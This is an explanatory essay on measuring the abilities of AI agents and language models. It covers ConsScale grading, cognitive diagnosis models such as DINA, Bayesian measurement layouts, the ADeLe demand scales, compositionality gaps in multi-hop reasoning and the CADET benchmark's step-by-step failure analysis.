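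This is a more plausible picture than a chain, but the evidence for the links still comes mostly from evolution and child development. One of the thesis's own ratings also seems to conflict with these links. In the thesis, five level 7 skills that involve a model of the self depend on the six level 6 skills. Yet a system for robot imagination is rated as having three of those five skills but only one of the six. Either some of the dependencies are not real or the rating is wrong. The rating may well be wrong, because it came from a quick method of inferring skills from a system's design instead of testing for them.

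The level and the score also do not reflect the branches. An agent that lacks one level 3 skill stays at level 2, even if nothing else it can do depends on that skill.

The revision also changed the grades by moving five skills from level 4 to level 3. This lowered the grade of CC-Bot2, which Arrabales and Jorge Muñoz built for Unreal Tournament 2004. The thesis credits the bot with six of the seven skills now in level 3, all but choosing what to store in memory, and with a few higher ones. It is therefore at level 2, with a score of 0.51. Under the 2009 list, the same skills would have put it at level 3, with a score of about 2.6. (The scores in the thesis fit the old formula with 8 and 512 in place of 10 and 1,000, since the largest level now has eight skills.)

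Arrabales Moreno discusses two further weaknesses. The first is that each skill counts as either present or absent, although real results are often in between. One robot recognised itself in a mirror about 70% of the time, and it is unclear whether that counts as self-recognition. Partial credit would help in such cases. The second is that the same skill can be much harder in one setting than in another, so scores from different settings are not really comparable. For a bot, choosing a relevant action may only mean not firing at walls while running away, whereas a robot may have to choose which way to move its arm to knock over an object.

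### Comparison with human judges

The scale can also be compared with human judgement through CC-Bot2, which won the BotPrize in 2010. In this contest, bots and people play under random names, and the people mark other players as human or bot. They judged CC-Bot2 to be human in 31.8% of 44 votes. The runner-up got 27.3%, but with so few votes the difference could easily be due to chance. Arrabales and Muñoz say that their bot narrowed the gap with human players, since the least human-looking person scored only about 35%. But some judges later admitted that they had sometimes pretended to be bots, which probably lowered the human scores.

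So the bot that people found most human was at level 2. The thesis puts two designs for complete artificial minds at level 6, with scores of 102 and 114, about 200 times as high, although neither had been fully built. This compares ratings based on descriptions with the performance of a working program, and it includes votes for only one rated system, so it cannot show whether ConsScale scores and human judgements tend to rise together.

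Arrabales Moreno did make a testable prediction, that a bot at about level 4 or 5 should be able to pass this version of the Turing test. Two bots passed it in 2012. UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* reports that both winners of that year's contest received a humanness rating of 52%, while human players averaged 40%. If either bot turned out to be at level 2 or 3, the prediction would be wrong. That result would also suggest that seeming human in a shooting game takes few of the skills on the scale.

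### How a language model would be graded

A language model that writes fluently but has no robot body would not automatically be at level −1, even though the designers call that level "disembodied". This is because the scale also covers software and counts sending a message as an action.

The thesis rates ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA found keywords in what a user typed and filled in prepared replies. Arrabales Moreno credits it with a level 9 skill, accurately reporting its mental content, but places it at level 2 with a score of 0.19. The low score seems right, but the credit for the level 9 skill seems wrong because ELIZA had no thoughts to report. This example shows how easily a program that produces fluent text can be credited with a skill it lacks.

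Modern models are far more capable. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, people who chatted with it and a person at the same time picked it as the human 73% of the time. Passing the Turing test is a level 10 skill, but level 3 requires an agent to use information about the state of its own body, and a text-only model has no sensors to provide it.

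Suppose, generously, that a model has every skill in the 2009 list up to level 10 except the three that explicitly involve a body. These are sensing its own state (level 3), emotions that affect its body and an accurate map of its body (both level 6). The model would be at level 2, alongside Reactive-Bot. It would score about 22, which is between the scores of a complete level 4 agent and a complete level 5 agent. If it also had those three skills, it would score 746.

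The grade also depends heavily on interpretation. A model that works as a software agent can check how much memory its computer has left, or notice that a command has failed. If a tester counts this as the model sensing its own state, the model passes level 3 and may rise several levels at once. Testers should decide what counts as a body before they see the results.

Even with that settled, a single level is a poor summary of such an uneven system. A Level 2 rating might be a helpful warning to someone who wants to have the model control a robot, but it is irrelevant to someone who wants help with a contract.

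### Separate scores for each ability

Recent proposals for measuring general intelligence in AI avoid this problem by giving each ability its own score. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. The list has ten areas:

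- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each area is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. On a cumulative scale with long-term memory near the bottom, that zero would have kept GPT-5 at a low level, and its mathematics score would not have counted.

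Adding up the area scores creates the opposite problem, because the total hides a zero in any single area. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to form any lasting memories, which would severely limit what it could do. They therefore publish the ten separate scores as well as the total.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) emphasises a system's profile across ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory, reasoning and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Researchers would give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, then report where each system falls in the range of human performance on each faculty. Two of the ten, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on the others, but the framework does not make the score on one faculty conditional on the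 score on another.

An ability profile is much more informative than a level or a total, but it can make abilities look more separate than they are. A model that scores low on vision because it misreads small labels may also score low on reasoning about diagrams, even if its reasoning is sound, so both scores reflect one weakness. ConsScale's designers were right that the order of skills matters, because a tester who knows that the reasoning test requires sight will check the model's sight first.

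Separate scores also don't show whether a system can use its abilities together, and neither does ConsScale. Its formula gives extra credit to agents that have many related skills, but an agent can earn this credit by showing each skill on a different occasion.

For a battery with an assumed order of skills, the best report is probably the full profile together with the order. Readers can then work out a cumulative level themselves, and recalculate it if they think the order is wrong. CC-Bot2 could be regraded under the 2009 list only because the thesis gives its individual skills.

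## Inferring which ability was missing

When an agent fails a composite test, any of several abilities may be missing, but its other results can narrow down the cause. If it has repeatedly shown that it can remember places and get around walls, a failure to find hidden food suggests that it lacks object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this inference triangulation. It can be quantified to show how strong the evidence from a single failure is.

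### The DINA model

Teachers have a similar problem when a pupil gets a sum wrong, because the pupil could lack any of the skills it requires. Education researchers have developed cognitive diagnosis models, which use each person's right and wrong answers to estimate which skills they have. One of the simplest is the DINA model, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It treats every test as conjunctive, meaning that a person needs all the required skills to pass, but allows for some noise.

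The tester first draws up a table, known as a Q-matrix, of which skills each test needs. Each test also has a slip rate s, the chance that a subject with all the skills fails anyway, and a guess rate g, the chance that a subject without all of them passes anyway. The chance of a pass is

- 1 − s, if the subject has every skill that the test needs
- g, if the subject lacks one or more of them.

It is a strong assumption that an agent lacking one skill has the same chance of a right answer as an agent lacking three, and some models relax it. For example, *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, a 2026 study of reasoning in mechanics, uses a generalised model in which having only some of the skills can still raise that chance.

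### A worked example

Suppose a hidden-food test needs object permanence, memory and navigation, and the tester already knows the agent can see. Before the test, the tester assumes a 50% chance that the agent has each skill, independently of the others. The slip rate is 10% and the guess rate is 20%. The agent fails the test once.

If the agent has object permanence, there is a one in four chance that it also has the other two skills. Its chance of failing is therefore

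¼ × 0.1 + ¾ × 0.8 = 0.625.

If it lacks object permanence, its chance of failing is 0.8. The two possibilities were equally likely at the start, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it has object permanence is now

0.625 ÷ (0.625 + 0.8) ≈ 44%.

One failure has lowered the estimate by only six percentage points, because the agent would probably have failed even with object permanence.

Now suppose that the agent has also passed one test that needs only memory and one that needs only navigation, with the same slip and guess rates. Each pass raises the chance that it has that skill to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, so the chance that it has both is 67%. An agent with object permanence would then have a 0.67 × 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33 chance of failing the hidden-food test, and the estimate for object permanence falls to 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.8), or about 29%. If the tester were certain that the agent had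 both skills, the estimate would fall to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%.

The table adds what happens if the agent goes on failing the hidden-food test, however many times the tester repeats it.

| Evidence about memory and navigation | Chance of object permanence after one failure | Lowest it can go with more failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 43% |
| One pass on each | 29% | 25% |
| Two passes on each | 17% | 8% |
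| Certain that the agent has both | 11% | 0% |

Repeating the hidden-food test is almost useless in the first row because it can prove that the agent lacks some ability but can't show which one. Two short tests of the other skills are far more useful for identifying the missing ability than a hundred more failures on the hidden-food test.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The example assumes that having one skill doesn't change the chance of having another. Real agents often differ in overall quality, and a well-trained one tends to have most skills. In the extreme case, an agent has either all three skills or none. With the same slip and guess rates, an agent that passes the memory and navigation tests but fails the hidden-food test then has a 72% chance of having object permanence. Its passes are evidence that it has all three skills, so the failure was probably a slip. Real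 cases will usually fall between these two assumptions, so a tester should state which assumption a diagnosis uses and, if possible, repeat the failed test. In the extreme case, a second failure would lower the chance from 72% to 24%.

The diagnosis also depends on the Q-matrix. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024), another study of physics tests, warns that errors in it can lead to wrong diagnoses of students' skills. For example, if an agent can do the food task by keeping the right wall in view, a tester who lists memory as necessary will count its successes as evidence of memory, which it may not have.

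If every test in a battery that needs memory also needs object permanence, the results cannot distinguish an agent that has memory but lacks object permanence from an agent that lacks both. The battery needs at least one memory test in which nothing is hidden.

### Measurement layouts

In the DINA model, a subject either has a skill or lacks it. This is too crude for many skills, since an agent may remember a place for two seconds but forget it after four. Burden and colleagues therefore use "measurement layouts", which compare how much of an ability an agent has with how much of it a test demands.

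A measurement layout is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. It has four kinds of input:

- Demands: features of the test that make it harder, such as the distance to the food.
- Abilities: how large a demand of each kind the agent can meet.
- Biases: preferences that help on some tests and hurt on others, such as a tendency to turn right.
- Noise: how far the agent's results depend on something that the layout leaves out.

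The layout for the basic tasks from the Animal-AI competition is a simple example. Let σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when x is 0. Then

navigation = σ(navigation ability − distance + side bias)

sight = σ(visual ability − smallness of the food)

chance of a pass = (1 − noise) × navigation × sight + noise × c,

where c is a constant. Distance counts for up to one and a half times as much if the food starts behind the agent. The side bias raises the result if the food is on the agent's preferred side and lowers it if the food is on the other.

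Abilities have the same units as demands, which makes them easy to interpret. If an agent with a navigation ability of 2.5 sees the food and has no side bias, it has a 50% chance of reaching food 2.5 units straight ahead and about an 8% chance at 5 units.

The layout multiplies navigation by sight because the tasks are conjunctive, meaning that an agent needs both abilities to succeed. For a compensatory task, where strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, the designer would add the terms instead. An intermediate type of average can represent partial compensation. One ability can also depend on another, as in the layout for object permanence, where an agent's memory performance is one of the factors in its object permanence performance.

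To profile an agent, the researchers work backwards from its results to its abilities. They start with almost no assumptions about those abilities, and a program samples many combinations of values, favouring those that would make the agent's actual passes and failures likely. This gives an estimate of each ability with a margin of uncertainty. The researchers can then use the layout with these estimates to predict how the agent will do on any new test whose demands are known.

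### Why one agent is enough

Psychologists usually profile people by comparing them with other people. Factor analysis identifies groups of test scores that rise and fall together across people, so it does not work with a single subject. Item response theory, which many large examinations use, estimates how hard each question is from how many people get it right, and how able each person is from which questions they get right. Both estimates can change when other people join the sample. This is tolerable when testing humans, who change slowly as a group, but the set of AI systems worth testing changes every few months.

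A measurement layout bases a test's difficulty on features of the test itself, such as the distance to the food, which don't depend on how other subjects perform. The DINA model can also diagnose a single agent, as in the worked example, but only if the tester already knows the slip and guess rates. In practice, researchers usually estimate those rates from the results of many subjects.

Using a layout has two drawbacks. The agent has to take many tests with varied demands, because its own results are the only data. Somebody also has to know the task well enough to list the demands and say how they combine. A layout can estimate only the abilities and biases that its designer thought of, whereas results from a population of agents can sometimes reveal an unexpected pattern.

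### The competition entrants

Burden and colleagues first profiled the 68 competition entrants on 69 basic tasks. None of the tasks tested navigation or sight alone, so they estimated both abilities from how each entrant's failures varied with the distance, position and size of the food. Entrants who were better at one ability tended to be better at the other, but some with nearly the same total seemed to differ clearly in their abilities. The table gives three examples, with standard deviations.

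| Entrant | Tasks passed | Navigation (out of 5.3) | Sight (out of 1.9) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Juohmaru | 54% | 2.50 ± 1.08 | 0.92 ± 0.44 | 0.26 |
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 | 0.48 |

AirbrainNM apparently failed mostly because it could not get to distant food, and daydayup because it did not see small food, so improving them would require different changes. But the margins overlap, and the high noise for daydayup means size and distance explain its results poorly. With 69 tasks, these profiles are good hypotheses to test further.

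The researchers also hid a fifth of the tasks from the program and had it predict the results. Its predictions were better than using the entrant's overall pass rate for entrants that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, but not for the strongest and weakest entrants. The published formula may be part of the reason. In it, visual ability goes no higher than 1.9, so even with the largest food the chance of a pass cannot exceed σ(1.9), or 87%, yet the best entrants passed 99%.

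### Thirty simulated agents

Nobody knew the entrants' true abilities, so this study could not show whether the profiles were right. For a second study, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and used fixed rules to generate their results on O-PIAAGETS, an object-permanence battery. Team B designed the layout and profiled the agents without knowing the rules, although both teams knew the battery.

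Five agents, including one that passed every test, served as reference points. Eleven had object permanence but also a specific weakness. Twelve did well on some types of test and badly on others. The remaining two, the "fraudsters", only went to where they had last seen the food.

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly, including all five reference points and most of the agents with a specific weakness. For example, two of the agents each passed about half the tests. One had a 50% chance of passing each test. The other had object permanence and passed 95% of the time without lava but 10% of the time with it. The estimates distinguished them by giving the random agent middling abilities and a noise level of 0.98, and the other agent 0.08 out of 1 for coping with lava and nearly full marks for everything else.

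The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for each ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers the 13 agents that Team A built using only features in Team B's layout.

| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents that fit the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Sight | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Coping with lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
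| Coping with platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Using ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so the error of 0.38 for ramps is large. When the layout included everything that affected the agent, the estimates of object permanence were much better, but the estimates of sight and memory were not.

Some errors came from the arrows in the layout. One agent had object permanence but a poor memory. Because an arrow led from memory to object permanence, Team B concluded that the agent was weak in memory and slightly weak in object permanence.

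Other errors came from missing features. One agent could find the food only in the cup tests, but the layout did not account for the type of test. Team B suspected trouble with platforms and object permanence. The agent passed 51% of the battery, which matches passing only the 521 basic tests and the 598 cup tests and controls, out of 2,188. Team B's suspicion was therefore reasonable, because the agent must have failed even the controls with visible food in the other types of test, which a lack of object permanence would not explain.

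### Why the fraudsters got through

Team B judged that both fraudsters had object permanence, partly because the battery had so few chick tests, the only ones that could expose them. The layout also had no way to represent what the fraudsters were doing. It measured the demand on object permanence by the number of hiding places and how long the food was hidden. An agent that can handle twelve holes should be able to handle a choice of two sides, so low object permanence was a poor explanation for failing the chick tests, and the program could treat these few failures as noise.

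The usual warning signs were absent too. Burden and colleagues advise revising a layout if its estimates remain uncertain, but the estimate of object permanence for the fraudster that never slipped was 50 ± 1.5, practically the same as the 50 ± 1.4 for the agent that passed everything. Predictions of the fraudster's results on new tests were also very accurate, because its rule works on most of them. Accurate predictions on similar tests therefore don't prove that the profile is right.

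The fraudsters would have been easy to detect if the layout had included their rule as a rival explanation. Suppose a tester considers object permanence and the last-seen rule equally likely, and uses the slip and guess rates from the worked example. Cup tests can't distinguish the two, because both predict a pass. But a failed chick test is eight times as likely under the rule, so one failure lowers the chance of object permanence to 11%, and a second lowers it to 1.5%.

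Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the chick tests. A more general precaution is to compare predicted and actual pass rates separately for each type of test. If a layout predicts success on nearly all the chick tests but the agent failed them, the layout must be missing something. This check can reveal an unlisted route even if nobody thought of it beforehand, provided the battery contains tests on which that route fails.

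### Cognitive diagnosis of language models

Researchers have recently applied both approaches to language models. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted the DINA model to the answers that 2,765 language models gave to 903 difficult mathematics questions. They distinguished 28 skills, which allow about 268 million (2²⁸) possible profiles.

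At this scale, experts can't practically work out which skills every question needs. Liu, Xu and Gu had a program group the questions by the similarity of their text and worked solutions, and used Gemini 3 Pro to describe the skill each group seemed to need. Each question started with one skill, which could be replaced or supplemented based on the models' results. The final assignments mostly matched the original groups. But questions on the same topic tend to use similar words, so some of the 28 "skills" may really be topics, in which case a model's failure on those groups wouldn't reveal which ability it lacks.

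Related work differs mainly in where the list of skills comes from. In *From Scores to Skills* (2025), experts specify the skills needed to answer finance questions. *SkillEval* (2026) extracts the skills from the questions and uses a neural network to estimate each model's proficiency. All three learn from the results of many models at once.

### Profiles from the demands of each question

For language models, the closest counterpart to a measurement layout is ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduced its scales for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings on a sample of the questions agreed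 well with those of five people.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. As with a layout, the estimate for one model does not depend on the other models' results.

Comparing a model's abilities with a test's demands can explain puzzling scores. A version of DeepSeek's R1 with 14 billion parameters scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; 61.8% on the easier half of the olympiad-style benchmark OlymMATH; 59.1% on the science benchmark GPQA; and 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH. People have used all four as tests of reasoning. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easier half of OlymMATH, yet the model scored slightly lower on it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the high level of scientific knowledge that GPQA requires. Someone who took the GPQA score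 as a measure of reasoning would wrongly blame the model's reasoning for the lower score.

However, the method can lead to a similar mistake. To estimate logical reasoning at level 4, for instance, the researchers use all questions that have a 4 for logic and no higher number on any other scale. Some of these may also have a 4 for scientific knowledge. A model that reasons well but knows little science will fail them, and its estimate for logic will fall. A measurement layout would model all the demands together and could attribute such failures to a lack of scientific knowledge.

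#### How well the profiles predict

Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate program for each model to predict, from the demands of a question, whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, which would be 50% by guessing. The average was 84% for questions from familiar benchmarks, 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar benchmarks and worse on new ones.

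Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on new tasks. This seems to be a misreading. The published figures for these models, 88% and 87%, are for familiar benchmarks and measure how well the program ranks questions, not the share of its predictions that are correct.

Part of the predictive power has little to do with abilities. In their supplement, the researchers report that a program still scored 74% on familiar benchmarks when its only information was how unusual a question was, how long it would take a person and how easy it was to guess. Length matters because small errors add up, even if no single step is hard.

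The supplement also compares ways of combining the abilities without any training. Multiplying the chances of meeting each demand, as for a conjunctive task, ranked questions correctly 73.8% of the time. Averaging them, as for a compensatory task, gave 74.1%, and a formula in between gave 75.7%. These results don't show that most questions are partly compensatory, because the formula treats the chance of guessing correctly as one more factor. That chance is zero for an open-ended question, so the multiplying version, taken literally, predicts certain failure on every such question, however able the model is. In the DINA model, by contrast, guessing matters only when a skill is missing.

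ADeLe has few questions at level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, answered 84% of the battery correctly, so ADeLe would need harder questions to profile the best models of late 2026. It also covers only text. Extending it to agents and multimodal models would require new scales for demands such as how long an object stays out of sight, which Burden and colleagues could get directly from the design of each test.

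## Separating a missing skill from a failure to combine skills

The DINA model assumes that a subject with every skill a test needs will pass, apart from occasional slips. It cannot represent an agent that has each skill separately but forgets the right wall while crossing a ramp. A tester using the model would attribute this agent's failures to slips or, if there were many, to the lack of a skill it actually has. To detect a failure to combine skills, the tester needs separate results for the individual skills and for the test that combines them.

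### A check that needs only pass rates

Suppose a composite test has three parts, and every item comes with a matching test of each part. For example, if the food in one item stays hidden behind the left wall for ten seconds, the memory test for that item uses the same wall and delay. An agent passes 90% of the tests of the first part, 80% of the second and 70% of the third.

If every part is necessary, the agent cannot pass more than 70% of the composite items, because on the other 30% it fails a part that it needs. How often it passes all three parts depends on how its failures overlap. If it fails the easier parts only on items where it also fails the hardest one, it passes all three on 70% of items. If no two failures fall on the same item, they affect 10% + 20% + 30% = 60% of items, and it passes all three on the other 40%. For n parts with pass rates p₁ to pₙ, the limits are

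p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ share of items with every part passed ≤ lowest pass rate,

with 0 as the lower limit if the sum is negative. If the agent's successes on the three parts are independent, the share is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%.

The tester can compare the composite pass rate with this range:

- Above 70%, the agent passed some items without one of the parts. The part may be unnecessary, or the agent may have guessed. With three hiding places, an agent that guesses whenever it fails a part is still right a third of the time, which raises the limit from 70% to 80%.
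- Below 40%, there must be items on which the agent passed every part and failed the whole. If the composite rate is 25%, this happened on at least 15% of items. The agent may be unable to combine the skills, but the composite test may also need a skill that nobody listed.
- Between 40% and 70%, the rates alone settle nothing. An agent would score 45% if it passed all the parts on 45% of items and combined them perfectly. It would also score 45% if it passed all the parts on 70% of items and failed to combine them on more than a third of those.

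Some researchers use the rate expected if successes are independent as a benchmark. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) pairs school mathematics questions so that the second needs the answer to the first, and compares a model's accuracy on the pairs with the product of its accuracies on the two sets of questions. This is reasonable if the two questions in a pair are otherwise unrelated. In an arena, items that are hard for one skill are often hard for another. For example, the agent takes longer to reach a distant wall and so has to remember it for longer. The agent may then pass all three parts on far more than 50.4% of items, so a composite rate of 50% could hide many failures to combine the skills.

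A part test that is harder than the composite needs can make a necessary skill look unnecessary, as probably happened with OLMo 2's first-letter task. It can also hide a failure to combine skills. Suppose the third part is memory, and the agent passes only 70% of the memory tests because the food is hidden for longer than in the composite. With the same delay as the composite, it would pass 95%, and the range would be 65% to 80%. A composite rate of 50% would then mean that the agent passed every part but failed the whole on at least 15% of items. The tester would miss this failure, because 50% falls within the 40% to 70% range calculated from the harder memory tests.

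The check works best for tests with a few parts that the subject nearly always passes. With ten parts at 90% each, the range runs from 0 to 90%, so even a composite rate of 0 would not show a failure to combine them. Sampling error can also put a composite rate outside the range. On 100 items, a pass rate of 70% on one part has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so a composite rate of 73% is no reason to doubt that every part is necessary.

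Small language models provide clear cases of a failure to combine skills. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model with 124 million parameters correctly answered 93% of questions about single facts but only 1% of questions that join two facts. If it knew both kinds of fact equally well, it must have known both facts in at least 86% of the joined questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for larger models. They completed a sentence about a person's year of birth correctly at least 99.1% of the time, but most scored close to chance when they had to work out the year through another person. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%.

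### The compositionality gap

A tester who keeps the result for every item does not need these limits and can look directly at the items on which the subject passed every part. The compositionality gap is the share of those items on which the subject fails the composite. If a subject passes all three parts on 60 items out of 100 and passes the composite on 45 of those 60, its gap is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%. The tester could not have calculated this gap from a composite rate of 45% alone.

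Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. They asked models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family questions that required two facts, or "hops", such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The models often got such questions wrong despite answering both parts correctly, and making the models larger did not solve the problem.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models. The table gives the results for four tasks, including finding the birth year of a book's author and translating a word's opposite into Spanish.

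| Comparison | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns, and Llama showed no improvement from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. Models that reason at length before answering also did better, though the researchers note that o4-mini's developer has not published enough about it to say why.

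Some of the gap may come from facts that a model only half knows. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) argues that one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, so it also requires a model to answer several wordings of each question consistently. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the usual check failed this stricter one. Even with the stricter check, three models that were almost equally reliable on single facts failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the questions that combined two facts, though each figure is based on only 17 to 25 questions. When the models could write out their reasoning, the remaining failures fell to between a fifth and a third of their previous level.

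The likely reason is that a transformer processes text in a fixed sequence of layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that the lower layers find the first fact (who directed the film) and the upper layers use it to look up the second (when that person was born). If the model finds the first fact in too late a layer, too few layers are left for the second step. A model that writes down the director's name can start the second step from the lowest layer.

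Models have also become better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. A forum post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reports results on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. When answering immediately, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-fact questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. These scores don't account for whether the models knew each fact, so some of the errors may come from missing knowledge.

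A pass does not show that a model used the parts, either. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for traces of the intermediate result inside a Llama 3 model. They could see a word's opposite appear before the model translated it into Spanish, but when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no sign of the director. *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (2022) also proposes counting answers that are "right for the wrong reasons", where the model gets the whole question right but at least one part wrong.

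### Changing the earlier steps: CADET

The gap shows that something goes wrong between the parts and the whole, but not which step is responsible. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that step by changing the results of earlier ones. Their benchmark, CADET, splits ten composite tasks for multimodal models into 46 "unit tasks" with more than 33,000 questions. In one composite task, the model has to add up the numbers on the top faces of several dice. It first has to find the dice, recognise which face of each is on top and count the spots on that face.

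The researchers ran 12 models under three conditions, which give three measures of how well a model does a step:

- Natural capability (NC) is its success rate when it has to do the earlier steps itself.
- Intrinsic capability (IC) is its success rate when the prompt contains the correct answers to all the earlier steps. If an answer is a location, the researchers also mark it on the image.
- Resilience capability (RC) is its success rate when the prompt contains wrong answers to all the earlier steps.

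If IC is much higher than NC, the researchers attribute the failure to the earlier steps. If IC is also low, they attribute it to the step itself. The table shows the averages for the 30 unit tasks that have earlier steps.

| Category | NC | IC | RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

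Models working alone did worst on the cognitive tasks, which involve counting, arithmetic, planning or explaining causes. Giving them correct answers to the earlier steps removed more than half of the errors and moved these tasks into second place. On spatial tasks, such as judging distance or viewpoint, it removed only about a quarter of the errors. Much of the trouble on the cognitive tasks therefore started in the earlier steps, but someone who saw only the scores of models working alone would conclude that reasoning was their main weakness.

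The same comparison can explain a difference between two models. Unaided, GPT-5.4 scored 0.59 on cognitive tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.48. With the earlier steps done for them, both scored 0.84, so they seem to differ mainly in how well they do those steps.

#### The S-score and the N-score

Two further measures show how much each earlier step matters to the final result. The S-score, for sufficiency, is the share of failures that disappear when the researchers supply the correct answer to one step and leave the rest to the model:

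S = (success with this step supplied − success with nothing supplied) ÷ (1 − success with nothing supplied)

In one task, a model has to put pictures taken from several cameras in order of time. Supplying only the cameras' viewpoints raised success from 0.27 to 0.65. The S-score is therefore

(0.65 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27) = 0.38 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 0.52,

so this one step recovered 52% of the failures.

The N-score, for necessity, starts from the opposite situation, in which the model has the correct answers to all the earlier steps. It is the share of successes that disappear when the researchers withhold one of them:

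N = (success with every step supplied − success with every step but this one) ÷ success with every step supplied

For example, if success falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when the researchers withhold the viewpoints, the N-score is 0.25. Either score counts as 0 if its formula gives a negative number. The researchers also calculated versions with wrong answers and found that a wrong answer to one step usually did much more harm than no answer.

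#### The best step to supply

On average, supplying the single step with the highest S-score produced 84% of the gain from supplying every step. This step was rarely the one that models found hardest on its own. In the camera task, models were weakest at judging whether objects were interacting, but supplying the viewpoints helped more.

By definition, no other single step can produce a larger gain than the one with the highest S-score. In tasks with about three earlier steps, choosing the weakest step instead lost only about eight percentage points of the full gain. In tasks with about five, the best step produced 76% of the full gain and the weakest only 36%. The same steps tended to have high S-scores across models, so the result is probably not just noise. A tester who wants to improve a system therefore has good reason to try supplying each step before working on the weakest one.

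However, a high S-score doesn't mean that the model lacked only that skill. In a task that involves counting notes in sheet music, the researchers supplied the answer to each of the three earlier steps on its own, and each answer recovered between 51% and 59% of the failures. These shares add up to more than 150%, so some failures were recovered by more than one answer. That couldn't happen if each answer made up for a different missing skill, because supplying one would leave the other missing. The answers must overlap, perhaps because a model that knows one can work out another.

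### What else an inserted answer changes

If a model succeeds when the prompt gives it the correct result of an earlier step, it can use that result, but it may not be able to produce the result itself or do so at the right moment in a longer task. Hu and colleagues call the difference between IC and NC "cascading error", which suggests that the model got an earlier step wrong. But the same difference could appear if the model can do the step when asked and fails to use that skill in the full task.

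There is good evidence that this can happen. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested open models with reasoning switched off, using only questions whose individual facts each model knew. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names, they always succeeded with two and got at least 94% right with three. So supplying a fact can help a great deal even if the model already knows it. (The models in CADET were allowed to reason, which should make this problem smaller.)

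An insertion also reveals which questions need answering. To measure this effect, Hu and colleagues gave two models the questions without the answers, and average success rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Adding written answers raised it to 0.71, and also marking the image raised it to 0.74, so the questions alone account for about a quarter of the total gain.

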